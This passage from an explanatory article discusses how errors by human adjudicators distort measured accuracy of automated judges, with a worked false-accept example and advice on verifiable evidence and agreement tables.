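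### When the adjudicators are wrong

Human adjudicators also make mistakes, so one could object that adjudication only replaces one imperfect standard with another. Shi and colleagues had two experienced annotators identify why agents had failed in 200 attempts. The annotators' agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

The same formulas apply to an adjudicator as to a checker. Suppose an adjudicator accepts 3% of wrong outputs and rejects 3% of correct ones. A perfect judge would then have an apparent false-accept rate of 3% if half of the outputs are correct, and 22% if 90% are correct. Even careful human labels can therefore make a judge look lenient when the policy it judges is strong.

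The objection is a reason to ask adjudicators for evidence that others can check. An adjudicator who calls a program wrong can supply an input on which it fails, and anyone can run the program on that input. One who calls a mathematical answer wrong can often show the error by substituting the answer into the original equation. Showing that a program is correct is harder, so two people should independently review any verdict that a program is correct, especially when the judge rejected the program.

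Some tasks have no standard that is clearly better than the checker. The FDA advises researchers in this case to report agreement instead of accuracy. For a judge, this means publishing the full table of verdicts, along with how often the judge accepts outputs the checker accepts and how often it rejects outputs the checker rejects. If these rates are low, the judge may be worse or better than the checker, and the table alone is not enough to tell which.
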